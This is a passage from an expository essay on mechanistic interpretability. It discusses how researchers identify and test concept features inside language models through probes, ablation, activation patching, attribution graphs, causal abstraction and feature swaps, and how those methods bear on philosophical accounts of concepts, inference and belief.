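He suggests two partial remedies. One is to combine methods that work in different ways, since agreement between them is better evidence than any one alone. This guards against the flaws of a single method, but if every plane in the data is a shiny tube, all the methods may wrongly agree on "plane". His other suggestion, which deals with this problem better, is that researchers could create artificial pictures in which they control the parts of objects as well as the objects themselves. Pictures of a matt plane and a shiny tube without wings would help to show whether the unit responds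 to planes or to shiny tubes.

### New words for machine concepts

The candidate labels for a feature may all be wrong because no human language has a word for what it detects. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, imagines a network that makes good predictions from data that scientists barely understand. Unlike Clever Hans, the horse that only seemed to do arithmetic, this network relies on a real regularity, but nobody has a concept for it.

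Boge doesn't think that such a network has a concept either. He calls the relevant part of it a functional concept proxy, because it gives the network some of the abilities that a concept gives a person but fails in ways that a concept would not. According to one of the accounts he draws on, a thinker who has the concept of a colour must also have concepts of a contrasting colour and of two other contrasting properties, such as two shapes, that she can combine with the colours. This standard is much less demanding than Sellars's, but a single feature that is active on red things would not meet it. Researchers would have to find other features and show that the network combines them.

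Probes are little help with unfamiliar concepts. As Freiesleben notes, we need examples of a concept to train a probe for it, and we can't collect examples of something we can't recognise. An autoencoder might find a feature for such a concept, but a labelling model would describe it in existing words.

John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in a 2025 position paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, that people should invent new words. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. New words could name machine concepts that people need to learn, or human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts and specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controlled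 the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

Calling a feature "blick" instead of "red" keeps us from assuming that whatever follows from "red" also follows from the feature, a mistake that Firth's step encourages. But people already understand length and variety, so the demonstration doesn't show that they can learn a concept that only a machine has. For such a concept, they might learn to say "blick" whenever the feature is active but, like Firth's child, have no idea what follows from it.

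## Tracing what a feature does inside the network

To learn what follows from "blick", we would have to find out how the feature affects the rest of the network. Researchers study this with causal interventions, in which they change an activation while the network runs and see how this affects later layers and the answer.

### Removing activations and copying them

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a feature. If *v* is the feature's direction, with length 1, researchers replace the activations *h* with

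*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*.

In the two-unit example from the beginning, the activations (3, 1) measured 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Ablation subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8), leaving (1.44, −1.08), which measures 0 along that direction. If a network can't answer questions about dogs after researchers ablate its "dog" feature, its answers depended on the feature, but we don't know how. Removing a fuse can silence a car radio, although the fuse has nothing to do with music. If the answers stay the same, another part of the network may be doing the same job.

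Activation patching allows a more specific prediction. Suppose a language model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and completes the same sentence about Oakland, a city in California, with "Sacramento". Researchers could then:

1. Run the model on the Oakland sentence and record some of its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas sentence, replacing the matching activations with the recorded ones.
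3. Let the later layers continue, and check whether the answer is now "Sacramento".

If researchers copied a whole layer, the answer would have to change, because the later layers would receive exactly what they received for Oakland. The test is more informative if researchers copy only the part they think represents the state.

### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, completes the Dallas sentence. The model would give the same answer whether it had memorised that "Austin" goes with sentences like this or had first identified Texas as the state Dallas is in, and then Austin as the capital of Texas.

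They first built a more readable substitute for the model. It uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which learns to reproduce the output of the model's layers using a few features from a dictionary of 30 million. The transcoder doesn't replace attention, so they copied the attention patterns from the original model's run on this sentence. They also added error terms to make up any remaining difference between the substitute's activations and the original's.

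They then drew an attribution graph, in which each point is an active feature and each arrow shows how much one feature contributes to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, define the strength of an arrow as

*A* = *a* × *w*,

where *a* is the activation of the feature at the start of the arrow and *w* is the weight of the connection. The arrows into a feature add up to its total input. To take invented numbers, suppose "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 on "say Austin", while "say a capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. The input to "say Austin" is then 2 + 3 = 5. If it needs more than 4 to become active, neither feature would be enough without the other.

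Lindsey and colleagues named the features based on the text that activated them and grouped related ones by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" activated "Texas", "capital" activated "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". They also found "shortcut" reasoning alongside this two-step path that did not go through "Texas".

At this point the researchers had explained the substitute, but not the original model. The substitute gives the same answer to this sentence as the original only because the error terms make it match. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that the two work in the same way. This is the same problem as with the Clock and the Pizza, but between a model and the researchers' copy of it. Without error terms, their largest substitute for a smaller model gave the same next token as the original in only half of their test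 cases.

Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" feature, "Texas" and "say Austin" became less active while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. When they suppressed "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin" became less active while "Texas" hardly changed. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model produced something that wasn't a capital.

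Finally, they ran the sentence about Oakland to find the features for California. In the Dallas sentence, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model output "Sacramento". This is the most persuasive result, because merely damaging the model would be unlikely to make it output the capital of the state they had substituted.

The experiment tests part of the role of "Texas":

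| Part of the role | Example | Did the Dallas experiment test it? |
|---|---|---|
| A ground | It is in Dallas, so it is in Texas. | Yes, by suppressing "Dallas" |
| One consequence | It is in Texas, so the state capital is Austin. | Yes, by swapping "Texas" for "California" |
| Another consequence | It is in Texas, so it is in the United States. | No |
| An incompatibility | It is in Texas, so it is not in California. | No |
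| Something that defeats an inference | Texas has moved its capital to Houston, so the capital is no longer Austin. | No |

The untested rows also matter for naming the feature. A feature that meant only "governed from Austin" would pass the tests in the first two rows. To show that "Texas" is a better name, researchers would have to ask the network about something other than capitals and find that the same feature affected those answers too.

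Lindsey and colleagues chose the case because the method worked on it. They report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, without claiming the mechanisms are typical.

### When does a network carry out an algorithm?

The two-step account of the Dallas sentence is a simple causal model, in which the city determines the state and the state determines the capital. Researchers say that such a model is a *causal abstraction* of a network if intervening on the network has the same effects as intervening on the simple model. To compare the two, they need an alignment between them, which has two parts:

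- a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of the same length
- a choice of which entries on the new list stand for each step of the simple model

Suppose φ rewrites the activations for the Dallas sentence as (1, 5, 2) and those for the Oakland sentence as (1, 9, 4), and the second entry stands for the state. Researchers put Oakland's second entry into Dallas's list, which gives (1, 9, 2), turn this back into activations by reversing φ, and let the network continue. They make the same change in the simple model by setting the state to California. If both then give "Sacramento", they agree on this intervention. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of interventions on which they agree:

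IIA = (1/n) Σ 1[network's answerᵢ = simple model's answerᵢ].

This has the same form as B, the measure of behavioural agreement between a model and a person, but it uses interventions instead of ordinary inputs, so some of the same doubts apply. In particular, researchers usually train φ to make the two agree. As with Centaur, agreement is weak evidence if the training would have produced it anyway.

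In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and can still lead to every possible answer. φ can then use the information about both inputs to calculate the algorithm's answer itself, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. Similarly, a student could pass an oral exam whatever she said if her interpreter knew the subject and could translate her answers however he liked.

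They found such alignments in their experiments. In one task, a network had to decide whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, either both matching or both non-matching. With a complex enough φ, the algorithm could be aligned with an untrained network, which had random weights, with over 80 per cent accuracy. In another task, language models had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a book to". The algorithm first works out which name is repeated and then gives the other one. It could be aligned perfectly with language models that had random weights, and it could also be aligned with small trained models that had never learned the task.

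One remedy is to allow φ only to rotate or reflect the activations, so that each step of the algorithm corresponds to a set of directions. This makes φ much less able to produce the alignment by itself. With this restriction, the alignment on the names task became nearly perfect only once the language model was fully trained. But the restriction is justified only if the network does store the relevant information as directions. Sutter and colleagues say that they intuitively favour the restriction but cannot give a formal argument for it, and they recommend deciding case by case whether to use it.

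Another remedy is to test the alignment on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. It had apparently learned how to handle particular names without finding a general step in the network, much as the husky classifier had learned to rely on snow.

This objection applies less to the Dallas experiment. The transcoder had learned to reproduce the model's layers, not to make the swap succeed. Lindsey and colleagues also named and grouped the features before measuring the effects. They had some freedom in how strongly to activate the new features, and some other swaps needed stronger activation. But strength alone would not explain why activating the "California" features made the model answer "Sacramento".

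### Asking several questions about one feature

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study that tests more of a feature's role. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found directions by their effects instead of by the inputs that activate them. For each layer, they measured how a small change in its activations changes the activations of the final layer, and averaged the results over a thousand texts:

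*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer)/∂*h*(this layer).

They combined *J* with the weights the model uses to score possible next tokens, which gave a direction for every token. The further the activations lie along the "spider" direction, the more they push the model, on average, toward outputting "spider" at that point or later.

This method names a direction without inferring what it stands for from when it is active. But it relies on a single kind of effect, the output of a word, and Firth's child could also produce the word "red". To learn more about a direction's role, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two words in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the activations contained 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant", they would change the amounts to 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant".

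Researchers gave the model the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". It normally answered "8", but when they swapped its internal representations of "spider" and "ant", it answered "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. In similar swaps on 50 two-step questions, the answer changed as predicted in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

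The animals had to be exchanged earlier in the network than the numbers themselves, by a median of about 17 per cent, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "spider" direction simply contained a little of "8", both exchanges should work at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues ran the kind of test that was missing for "Texas". They replaced "France" with "China" in questions about the country's capital, language and continent, making the same change each time, and all the answers changed to the ones for China. If the direction they changed had meant only "governed from Paris", the answer about language should not have changed.

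They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, asking four questions about each category. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or about 40 per cent, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Most failures involved words whose directions were only weakly present before the swap. The model may represent small numbers in some other way, so a failed swap doesn't show that it can't make the inference.

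The study also found that a single direction may carry only part of a role. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" while it read a question about them:

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
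| Say "hello" in the language | "Hola" | "Bonjour" |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts the passage | Yes | Yes |

The model uses the direction to name the language and draw conclusions about it, but doesn't need the direction to write Spanish or notice French. A fluent speaker may similarly use the subjunctive correctly without thinking of it as the subjunctive. So this separation isn't a reason to deny that the model shares our concept of Spanish, but identifying the concept with the direction would leave out the ability to write the language.

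Gurnee and colleagues found a similar result for probes. For each unspoken step, such as "China", they built a probe by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the steps. They split the probe's direction into a part made up of word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, yet swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of 90 trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they held the word directions fixed. Most of what a probe detects may therefore have little to do with how the model reaches its answer.

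They also ablated the ten strongest word directions at each point in a text, except those for words the model was about to output. With the most extensive ablation, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still tell positive reviews from negative ones and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. So a model can lose much of its ability to draw inferences and still classify things correctly, and comparing its labels before and after the ablation would not have revealed the loss.

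### The case for understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that findings of this kind make it hard to maintain that language models only imitate patterns of words. They take understanding to involve grasping connections, and distinguish three levels of it:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different ways in which one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name, a description of it and a photograph of it.
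- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects features in ways that correspond to facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many memorised facts with a rule that unifies them, as when a network stops memorising sums and finds a way to add.

Like Freiesleben, they hold that a feature counts as a representation only if it affects the model's behaviour, and they add that it must also help to explain the model's success. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, and its strongest responses are only to the bridge. When Anthropic's researchers held the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

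This shows that the feature affects what the model outputs, but it is poor evidence of an inferential role. People who have the concept of a bridge know that bridges don't answer questions, so the concept should have prevented the answer. If an electrode in someone's brain made her talk about bridges, we would learn little about what she infers from something being a bridge. The swaps from "Texas" to "California" and from "France" to "China" are better evidence for Beckmann and Queloz's view, because the new answers follow from what the researchers put in.

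Holding a feature at ten times its maximum also pushes the network into a state that no input would produce. The Dallas experiment has a milder version of this problem, because Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by giving them negative activations, which never occur in normal use. Researchers can reduce the problem by copying only values that the network produces for other inputs, though the combination may still be unusual. They can also check whether any disturbance of the same size has the same effect by making equally large changes in random directions, a control that Gurnee and colleagues used in their ablation experiments.

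Beckmann and Queloz expect memorised answers and simple rules of thumb to exist alongside a model's more sophisticated mechanisms, as the shortcut from Dallas to Austin does. They do not claim that models understand just as people do. They conclude that we should ask which mechanism a model uses for a particular task rather than whether models understand in general.

### From concepts to beliefs

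A list of active features doesn't show how they are related. If "Dallas" and "California" are both active, the model may be processing the claim that Dallas is in California, the claim that it isn't, or the question of whether it is.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) argues that finding concepts is not enough, and that researchers should try to interpret AI systems in terms of *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that Dallas is in Texas. An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, intending to make it true or supposing it for the sake of argument. Researchers would need to identify both, because a model asked "If Dallas were in California, what would its state capital be?" should answer "Sacramento" without believing that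 Dallas is in California.

This suits Sellars's account, because people draw inferences from whole claims. "Dallas is in Texas" supports some conclusions and rules out others, but nothing follows from "Texas" alone. Attitudes also affect which inferences people can draw. Someone who only supposes that Dallas is in California can conclude that its state capital *would be* Sacramento, but she shouldn't act as if it is.

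Chalmers also distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at the moment, from dispositional ones, such as a sleeping geographer's belief that Dallas is in Texas. An attribution graph for one sentence could at most show an occurrent belief. To show a dispositional one, researchers would need to learn how the model responds across many sentences or how its weights store the fact.

The swap experiments give some evidence about propositions, because changing "Texas" to "California" changes what the model treats as the state containing Dallas. They don't show whether the model believed the new claim or only supposed it, because it would complete the sentence with "Sacramento" either way. We could learn more by keeping the swap in place and then asking the model where Dallas is, or having it plan a journey there.

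### Causes and reasons

Even a reliable causal connection may not be an inference. Someone may think "pepper" on hearing "salt and", and "chips" on hearing "fish and". If a model completes the phrases in the same way, replacing its internal representation of "salt" with that of "fish" would probably change "pepper" to "chips". This would look just like the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento", even though salt is not a reason to believe anything about pepper.

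To separate the two cases, we could test whether the connection responds to relevant information. Suppose we tell the model that Texas has moved its capital to Houston. If the connection works like an inference, "Texas" should stay active but lead to "Houston", and the model should also withdraw other conclusions, such as that the governor works in Austin. If "Texas" still leads to "Austin", the connection is more like the association between salt and pepper. Passing this test would show that the feature's causal role has the same pattern as a role in reasoning.

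It would not satisfy Sambrotta or Fenoglio, who think that giving a reason requires a commitment that the speaker can be held accountable for. In response to a related worry, Beckmann and Queloz argue that a feature can be *wrong*. Training selects a model's internal states for their effects, they argue, so a state can acquire the function of representing the bridge, and activating for something else is then an error. This provides a standard for applying a concept correctly, but it does not follow that the model recognises one claim as a reason for another.

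Researchers are also far from tracing a feature's whole role. Ameisen and colleagues report that the graph for a single prompt often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, even after they remove the less important parts. The first graphs took the model's attention as given, so they showed what information moved from one word to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention. Ameisen and colleagues also tried to read connections that hold across all prompts directly from the weights, but these were often harder to interpret than a graph for one prompt because features interfere with each other.

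A complete map of the network also doesn't show whether people use the same concept. Nobody can replace "Texas" with "California" inside a person and see whether she answers "Sacramento". We have to ask her what the capital would be if Dallas were in California, and what else would follow, so the human side of the comparison still depends on her answers.
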